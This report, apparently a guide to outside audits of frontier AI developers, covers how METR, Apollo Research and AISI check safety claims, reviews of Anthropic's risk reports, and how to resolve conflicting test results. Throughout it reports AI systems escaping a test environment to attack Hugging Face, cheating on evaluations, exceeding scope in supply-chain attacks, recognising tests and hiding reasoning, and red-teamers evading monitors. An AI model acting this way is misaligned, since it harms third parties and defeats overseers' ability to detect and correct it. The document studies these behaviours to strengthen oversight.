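Observers who don't see each other's findings can miss flaws. Suppose the outside auditor learns from support tickets in the first week that agents have been taking passwords from a shared folder. If she tells the adversarial tester, he can build such a folder into his next scenario and may quickly find a flaw he would otherwise have missed. But his result is then no longer an independent discovery, and since both observers have followed the tickets, perhaps neither has examined what agents do in a web browser.

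The loss of independence matters less for a failure that anyone can reproduce, because the developer can run the attack again. It matters more when observers estimate how often something happens or report that they found nothing, because two people who searched the same places on the same advice may well have missed the same problem.

If time allows, the team can work in two rounds. In the first, the observers work without seeing one another's findings and submit their own. In the second, they share everything and follow one another's leads. The final report states which round each finding came from. An observer who discovers a failure that is still causing harm should tell the others immediately.

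Two rounds are unrealistic when an evaluator has as little time as the four business days SecureBio had with Astra. The observers should then probably share leads from the start, because finding a few real flaws is more useful than getting independent null results from searches too short to find much.

### Apollo Research's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that embedded evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. A forerunner, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), sketched separate arguments a developer could use to show that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. Many of the assumptions behind those arguments were not yet met.

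Apollo's plan at OpenAI covers only subversion, not scheming in general. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. The plan's four claims cover, in order, training incentives, the results of tests and red teaming, internal use, and detectability.

The wording became weaker during the autumn. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on October 1, the second claim was that tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. In the November version, which thezvi reproduces, the claim is only that tests do not elicit it. In the fourth claim, which is about subversive reasoning, "would be detected" became "would be detectable". This difference matters in practice because reasoning can be readable when no monitor is reading it.

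For the claim about training, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence. Tests of checkpoints can reveal a tendency that appears during training and later disappears from view. They do not show whether the model earned rewards for that behaviour during training, so evaluators must also inspect the data, the training environments and the rewards. They can also review how the developer responded to warning signs. A company that repeatedly sees disturbing reasoning and trains the model on nicer-looking examples may in effect be teaching it to hide its reasoning.

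According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, training results with the available reasoning and rewards, and permission to query checkpoints. METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could serve as a second outside source if Apollo examines the same run. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI already gives some reason for concern. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), models in that work increasingly favoured their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed.

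Apollo can use OpenAI's results and its own experiments to check the claim about testing. Transluce may provide a second view, because its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can run some evaluations of their own as well as review OpenAI's. The two sources would be more independent if the staff ran their own evaluations before reviewing OpenAI's.

Evaluation awareness makes a null result here hard to interpret. Apollo Research warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless when it recognises a test and behave differently once deployed. Auditors can try to check whether the model thought it was being tested, but this is also difficult. OpenAI found that, late in one training run, a model's reasoning about its situation was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in an evaluation.

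For internal use, the main evidence is monitoring records, behaviour the monitors flagged and conversations with staff. UA.News reports that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI authorises, although it can suggest names. A safety claim about internal use needs its own evidence because tests can miss what happens in use. In an assessment dated July 9, 2026 and listed on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that began breaking out of an OpenAI test environment that same day and went on to attack Hugging Face.

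The incident does not disprove Apollo's finding, which was a comparison with other models. The agents were also trying to steal test answers, and whether breaking out to do so counts as subversion depends on how broadly one reads "control mechanisms". Apollo and OpenAI should agree on whether such cases count before anyone searches the logs.

Evidence on detectability includes tests of how well a model's written reasoning reflects what it does, and attacks on the monitors that read that reasoning. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment and had found new vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities count most directly against the October wording, because a monitor that an agent can evade does not detect the agent's reasoning, even if that reasoning is readable.

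The first three claims depend heavily on the fourth. OpenAI acknowledged that the results of its earlier anti-scheming study relied on being able to read and trust models' reasoning. If a model schemed skilfully and its reasoning were unreadable, the training records, tests and logs might all show no sign of it. Four favourable findings would therefore support the safety claim less strongly than if they were independent.

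Even if all four claims held, they would apply only to the models and periods OpenAI and Apollo agreed to examine. An agent could still misuse a customer's password openly, without trying to undermine oversight. The claims also would not show that staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm, or that the next model will behave the same way.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organised its evidence around a feared outcome instead of a developer's claims. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and nonpublic information about how it used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company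 and then a public one covering all four. The companies could withdraw without announcement and redact nonpublic information.

METR sorted the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt harm) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A rogue deployment requires all three, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. Showing that any one of them is unlikely is therefore enough to limit the risk, whereas in Apollo's plan the failure of any one claim undermines the case for safety.

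To assess means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used company information, six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and public reports of real-world performance. For motive, it relied largely on incidents, including some that companies had reported privately to METR and cases of cheating in METR's own tests. It also considered training incentives, but gave little weight to benchmarks of models' propensities or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Giving these little weight is somewhat at odds with Apollo's second claim, although red teaming can be more realistic than a benchmark.

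To assess opportunity, METR combined company information with the results of its attack on Anthropic's monitoring. The METR researcher, acting as an agent, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought the same attack would be very hard for models at the time, which needed written reasoning for hard tasks. The attack result alone would have made the safeguards look much worse.

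METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Its approach can use evidence that would be awkward to fit into a test of one claim, such as the absence of known cases outside artificial settings in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. But the conclusion depends more on METR's judgement about how to weigh different kinds of sources, and readers have no list of findings that would refute it.

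### Starting from an incident

METR's July 2026 framework starts from misbehaviour that has already occurred. According to The Decoder, investigators should first establish which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators then look for the cause, such as reinforcement learning that rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address it.

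This work also combines different kinds of evidence. Investigators need to read full transcripts, interview staff, run the models involved in similar situations, and search the training data for comparable episodes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR had documented the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research and was now investigating incidents at Anthropic.

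An incident proves that the failure can happen, but investigators can easily settle on the first plausible explanation. They can guard against this by writing down rival causes and what would refute each one, as in the second planning step. For causes in the training data, METR suggests a demanding test called ablation, in which researchers remove part of the data and study the effect on the model. If a model trained without the suspect material still steals passwords, that material cannot be the whole cause. If the thefts stop, the team can search other models' training for similar material and add that search to its next audit plan.

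## Checking a developer's statements against documents, staff and outside tests

When testing a model is not enough to verify a developer's statements, an auditor compares them with the company's records, its employees' accounts and outside tests. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026, describe this work in unusual detail.

### The review of October 2025

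*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against their developer's intentions. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that this model was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

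METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. Anthropic provided sample data from its earlier tests of the model and supplied or permitted other inputs.

| Input | What METR could check with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The unredacted report | Whether the public version left out anything important | It was the company's own account |
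| A draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Whether informed insiders had doubts about the argument | The reviewers were employees |
| Written answers to an assurance checklist | Assumptions that tests of the model cannot confirm | The company could be mistaken or selective |
| Apollo Research's observations, which METR could discuss with Apollo | Whether another outsider had noticed something different | Apollo had tested an early checkpoint |
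| Interviews with staff | Whether employees' memories matched the written answers | Few employees took part |

An assurance checklist is a list of assumptions that the auditor wants to rely on. For each one, the developer says whether it can confirm the assumption and briefly explains why. METR had first used such a checklist with OpenAI, whose answers, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), made it more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. The version for Anthropic included these assumptions:

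- Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities METR wanted to measure.
- The model did not receive lower rewards for writing down thoughts about deception, cheating or similar misbehaviour.
- At no point in training did anyone see the model deliberately perform badly in a test, and monitoring would have caught it.
- Staff had no tools or settings, unknown to METR, that brought out further abilities.
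- Researchers knew of nothing else essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

The last item, confirmation that nothing essential is missing, is useful because a company could otherwise leave out an awkward fact without making a false statement. But METR could publish only the questions, so readers don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

### Interviewing staff who had not seen the answers

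After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could then contact the volunteers and other employees privately.

An employee who has read the company's official answer may repeat it without meaning to mislead anyone. If she remembers little about a training run from several months ago, she can easily fill the gap with the company's version. If she remembers something different, she has to decide whether to contradict her employer. An employee who has not read the answer can describe what she remembers, and if the auditor finds that her account agrees with the company's, it is real corroboration.

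METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist. This gives anyone who knows an answer is wrong a chance to object, but employees who have read the answers can no longer give independent accounts in interviews. An auditor who wants both checks should therefore hold the interviews before circulating the answers.

METR had interviewed only one employee by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very weak evidence. Suppose that one in five of the relevant employees knows something that contradicts the checklist and would mention it if asked. Interviewing one of them at random would have a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and interviewing ten would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Volunteers are not a random sample, and the people who know the most awkward facts may be the least likely to come forward.

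### A "negligible" amount of training pressure

A follow-up question led to the most important correction in the 2025 review. Anthropic relied partly on Opus 4's written reasoning to argue that the model was not hiding dangerous goals. That evidence is weaker if rewards during training discouraged the model from mentioning misbehaviour.

In its checklist answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report, and later published information about the pressure on this model and two others.

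METR's question led Anthropic's staff to check what had happened in training, though METR did not discover the error itself. "Negligible" was also a poor answer to accept without details, because it does not specify a size. An auditor should instead ask how many training tasks let the grader see the model's reasoning, and how much that reasoning could change the reward.

The revision did not remove METR's concern that a model could learn through training not to write down its misaligned goals, and would then show very little sign of them. In the final review, METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

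Another request from METR led to a correction in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other case as serious.

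An outside request can thus be useful before the outsider reads anything, because someone at the company has to find and organize the records. In both cases Anthropic's staff looked properly and reported what they found, but an auditor should not assume that this will happen whenever an answer is wrong.

### Grading the disagreements

METR graded each main claim on three criteria. Adequacy of information is whether the developer presents its evidence clearly, without leaving gaps it could easily fill. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and is stated with the right amount of confidence. Agreement is whether METR itself considers the claim well supported, using evidence from the report or elsewhere.

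METR also graded each disagreement by severity:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

An earlier version of the 2025 review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic had dealt with many of the criticisms by revising its report, but the difference between the totals does not show how many, because some of the remaining issues were new and the company had settled others in conversation or in writing.

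Two of the three remaining significant issues concerned how the model might hide misalignment. One was the worry about unwritten goals, and the other was evaluation awareness, which METR thought might have affected Anthropic's tests more than the company claimed. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage such as poisoning a future model's training data. Existing models might be capable of this if the company took no precautions.

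Under these severity grades, a report with no critical issues may still fail to prove its conclusion. If METR accepts the conclusion on other grounds, it does not grade weaknesses in the report's argument as critical, because correcting them would not change METR's mind.

### The review of March 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points, and this time it marked which objections Anthropic's private answers had resolved or softened.

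Anthropic scanned its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of the tasks, and that staff had checked these by hand and found they looked no more worrying than the rest. This and other information led METR to downgrade an issue from significant to minor.

Opus 4.6 had scored higher than its predecessors in a test of whether it could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This answer made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments.

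In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. The comparison was rough because METR had used different software and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models. Still, the cheating and some odd behaviour that outside researchers had reported made METR doubt that Anthropic's tests had caught every kind of misalignment. It recorded "uncertain" agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests.

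METR nevertheless agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR published reviews of both versions, advising readers to start with the review of the original. The review of the revised report dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR listed the dropped issues, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered, unlike with the totals from 2025.

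### The review of May 2026 and the missing survey answer

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy for their results to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

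Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. At first, though, three had said that it was likely to meet it within three months and two that this was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that, on reflection, they had become more pessimistic about the model or had been thinking of a different threshold. It then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The company had counted this person as a no because it had decided that he or she "was clearly answering something different".

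METR had made a similar mistake. In its March review, METR said that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It was repeating Anthropic's account, but anyone who read both documents in March might have thought that an outside organisation had confirmed the result. Even in May, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The survey would have been weak evidence even with a correct count. The lowest probability participants could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance gave the same answer as someone who saw almost no chance. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk, which could correct overestimates of risk but not underestimates. The questionnaire asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low estimates. METR added that, in its experience, people are bad at judging how AI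 affects their own work.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had treated the risk as low as long as research was not fully automated, but a model that carried out all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up AI progress dramatically.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations had found the model less capable than feared, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR said, it would have asked for much more information and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it.

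The outside evidence is a good reason to accept the conclusion about Opus 4.6, which many people had used by then. It would help much less with a model that only the developer's staff could use, because the public would have no experience of it.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims, which makes it easier for an auditor to say exactly where she disagrees. It also lists as one of its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

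Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They did not have the employee-like access for METR that Anthropic announced after they had taken on the work. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

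Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also published a separate investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further than the review and said that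 the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements because some findings behind METR's conclusions about risk were redacted.

The October and November reviews examined different parts of the report, so greater access may have little to do with why METR was more critical in one than in the other.

### Whether the same faults recur

| Review published | Subject | METR's main criticism | METR's view of the risk |
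|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Too much confidence in written reasoning and in tests the model might recognise | Low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Evaluation awareness; weak evidence about the limits of the model's abilities | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | A weak and misreported survey; acceleration short of full automation left out | Very low |
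| October 2026 | Misalignment in models covered by the August report | Methodology | Low |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of July 15 | Models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold | Low |

Some faults recur. In both October 2025 and March 2026, METR objected that models might recognise Anthropic's tests and asked the company to say more precisely how capable a model would have to be to carry out sabotage. Grading pressure on models' written reasoning also came up again after the 2025 correction. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot".

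The survey is a less clear case. METR criticised it in March and May, but both reviews concerned reports from February, so Anthropic had no chance to run a better survey in between. The later reviews show some change. In May METR complained that Anthropic had ignored acceleration short of full automation, and by November METR was investigating acceleration itself. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report.

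METR has accepted the conclusion of low risk in all five reviews, but its reasons have differed. In March and May it relied partly on the model's uneventful public use, evidence that was not available when Anthropic first wrote its report. METR's grades for rigour are therefore a better guide than its agreement with the conclusions to whether Anthropic can establish the safety of its models by itself.

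### A procedure for checking a developer's statements

An auditor can begin by listing each statement in the developer's argument that would undermine the conclusion if it were false. She should also compare the argument with earlier versions. In March METR noticed that Anthropic's 2025 report had relied on the assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, and that the 2026 report no longer listed this assumption. It mattered because a model might have more opportunities for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards.

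She then traces each statement to a record made before the question arose, or as close to the original as possible. For a survey, she reads the 16 answers and the follow-up messages rather than the sentence that summarises them. For a statement that nothing bad happened, she also needs to know how much the records cover. In March METR recommended extending Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to closer to 100%. If a monitor checks a random 10% of sessions and catches every incident in them, there is still about a 35% chance that it will miss all of ten incidents that occur in separate sessions.

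Next she interviews people who do not know the official answer. She should choose them by their work, so that she does not hear only from volunteers, and interview enough of them to have a reasonable chance of finding someone who knows about a problem. Open questions are better than requests for confirmation. Asking an engineer "What could the grader see during training?" hints less at the expected answer than asking "Was the pressure on the reasoning negligible?"

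Where she can, the auditor repeats the developer's tests or runs her own. A new test helps only if it addresses the same statement the developer made. In 2025 METR considered running Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of misbehaving agents, but decided against it after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the collection did not closely match the behaviour the monitors were meant to catch. When a repeated test gives a different result, the auditor has to find out why before she treats the developer's figure as wrong.

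The table applies these steps to three statements like those in Anthropic's reports.

| Statement | Record to find | Question for someone who hasn't seen the answer | What to rerun | What may remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning" | Grader instructions and rewards for each training task | "What could the grader see?" | Grade saved answers with and without the reasoning, and compare the rewards | Whether the pressure changed what the model writes |
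| "No participant thought the model met the threshold" | Original answers and all follow-up messages | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%?" | The survey, with neutral wording and more people | Whether staff can judge what the model could do with better tools |
| "We found no concerning incidents" | Logs, monitoring coverage and incident reports | "What is the strangest thing an agent has done here?" | The monitor, on known incidents | Sessions that nobody recorded |

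Finally, the auditor lists what she could not check and says how much each item matters. In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into its newer models. METR was right to disclose this, because the estimates helped support the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. If a conclusion would fail without an unchecked statement, the auditor should make the conclusion conditional on that statement, because readers may overlook a caveat in an appendix.

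## Finding out why two observers disagree

When an outside evaluator repeats a developer's test and gets a different result, the two may have used different prompts, counted failures differently or tested different versions of the model. The developer may also have lied, but in the best-documented disagreements of 2026, a difference in method or model version either was enough to explain the discrepancy or might still be.

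### Eight causes, in the order to check them

An auditor should start with causes that are common and easy to check. She can compare two configuration records in an hour, whereas proving that somebody misled her may take months and will probably end her good relations with the company.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different configuration | Rerun one test under the other's configuration | The gap closes when nothing else changes |
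| Different question or scoring rule | Have both observers score the same transcripts | They disagree about the same behaviour |
| Chance | Calculate how often equal true rates would produce such a gap; run more trials | The gap is unremarkable and shrinks as trials accumulate |
| Different elicitation | Have each observer use the other's prompts and scenarios | The result depends on whose material they use |
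| Change over time | Run both tests on an archived version and on the current one | The observers agree about each version, but the versions differ |
| System behaves differently for each observer | Run an identical test from both observers' accounts, or hide who is testing | The result depends on who appears to be testing |
| Error or omission in a report | Recount from the raw transcripts and the full list of runs | The records give a different figure from the report |
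| Misrepresentation | Compare dated drafts and messages with what the company published | Someone knew the statement was misleading and published it anyway |

Checking whether chance explains the gap comes third, even though the calculation takes only a minute. It shows whether the two underlying rates are likely to differ, and tests with different prompts or scoring rules often have different rates anyway. The auditor should also change one thing at a time. If she changes the prompt and the scoring rule together and the gap closes, she won't know which of them caused the gap.

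### A worked example: 2% and 6%

Suppose a developer's team and an outside tester both measure how often an agent uses a password that nobody gave it. The team records 20 failures in 1,000 runs, or 2%, and the tester records 18 in 300, or 6%. Each run uses a different scenario, and the configuration records match. The observers then score each other's transcripts and agree on every failure and on a large sample of the passes.

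To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor assumes that both tests have the same true failure rate and estimates it from all the runs together:

p = (20 + 18) / (1,000 + 300) = 0.0292

The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is then

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/300)] = 0.0111

The observed gap is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, so

z = 0.04 / 0.0111 = 3.6

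Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about 3 times in 10,000, so it is a poor explanation. The true difference is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 percentage points.

The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. If each observer had run every scenario ten times, an unusually tempting scenario might have produced several failures by itself. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and z would fall to 3.6 / √3.7, or about 1.9. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. An auditor who ignores repeated scenarios can easily end up investigating a gap that is due to chance.

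In this example the scenarios are all different, so she moves on to elicitation. The tester spent two weeks revising his scenarios to make the permitted route more frustrating and the password easier to notice, while the team used its first drafts. She asks each observer to run 300 of the other's scenarios on the same version of the agent.

| Who ran the test | Team's scenarios | Tester's scenarios |
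|---|---|---|
| Developer's team | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 17 of 300 (5.7%) |
| Outside tester | 7 of 300 (2.3%) | 18 of 300 (6.0%) |

The failure rate depends on the scenarios and hardly at all on who runs them, so the tester's extra effort explains most of the gap. The swap also makes a change over time unlikely as a cause, because the later runs closely match the earlier ones. The agent is also unlikely to be responding to who is observing it, because it behaves much the same for both observers.

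If the tester had found about 6% with both sets of scenarios and the team had found about 2%, the auditor would have had to look for something that differed between the observers. She could have asked both to test an archived copy of the agent, and then asked the tester to use an employee's account. If the gap had remained, she would have checked the team's raw records. If she had found runs that the team left out of its total, she would have asked who decided to leave them out and why.

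### Why a red team's 40% does not contradict either rate

Suppose a red team also gets the agent to use the forbidden password in 40% of adaptive attempts. In an adaptive attempt, the attacker watches what the agent does, changes the scenario and tries again. The 40% is therefore the rate at which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, while the 2% and 6% are failure rates per run over scenarios the observers fixed in advance.

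An unskilled attacker can reach a figure like 40% just by repeating runs. If each run fails independently 6% of the time, and an attempt consists of eight runs, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.94⁸, or about 39%. A skilled attacker who learns from each run should need fewer runs. The auditor therefore needs to know how many runs the red team allowed itself per attempt to interpret the 40%.

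OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, handles this by giving results for different attack budgets. When an attacker has several attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it never gives unsafe help. The card also includes results from Gray Swan, an outside firm that tested whether instructions hidden in material an agent reads could make it do harm. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of these attacks was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

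The red team's 40% would contradict a different claim, namely that nobody can lead the agent out of its scope.

### Different configurations

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize had used two harnesses, which are the programs that present the game to the model and carry out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

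The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap between them. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. An auditor can accept both scores if she knows which of these two things she wants to find out.

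OpenAI had diagnosed much the same difference a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, examined some of its attempts. They noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. When they changed both settings and reran the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

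The staff did good diagnostic work because they tested their explanation instead of just offering it. But a developer has much more reason to look for faults behind a disappointing score than behind a flattering one, so auditors should ask whether the company checks its good results as carefully.

Journalists also compared scores across the two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which was still a very large improvement.

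Safeguards are another part of the configuration. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack systems outside its permitted scope during a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it touched no real systems.

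Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. In such an attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI removed filters that the public version of Astra has, so we can't take 29.2% as the public version's rate. The test is more informative about how Astra behaves when its filters fail or when someone runs it without them.

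### Different questions and scoring rules

OpenAI also tested whether Astra stayed within its scope by giving it extremely hard hacking tasks and planting an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI found no violations. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

Both OpenAI and AISI ran their tests without cyber safeguards, so safeguards cannot explain why AISI's results were so much worse. The tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI planted two services near the assigned target, whereas AISI made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. The wording of the instructions also mattered. According to the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples in AISI's test when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of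 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

However, OpenAI's test also relied on an unstated limit, so wording alone does not explain its result of zero. An auditor could separate the remaining explanations by adding apparent internet access to OpenAI's tasks and a forbidden local target to AISI's. Astra also often considered in its reasoning whether AISI's environment was simulated, and AISI did not know how much this affected the model's actions.

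The observers also need to agree on what counts as permission. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval. AISI counted the attacks as unsanctioned, but a more lenient scorer could argue that the reply had authorised some of them. AISI's July tests had a similar ambiguity. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in tests with live internet access, and OpenAI noted that AISI had never explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

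Scoring rules made an even bigger difference when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

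| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same data. More runs would narrow the intervals, but METR would still have to decide how to treat a run in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust and relied instead on other benchmark results and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model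 was not far ahead of its competitors.

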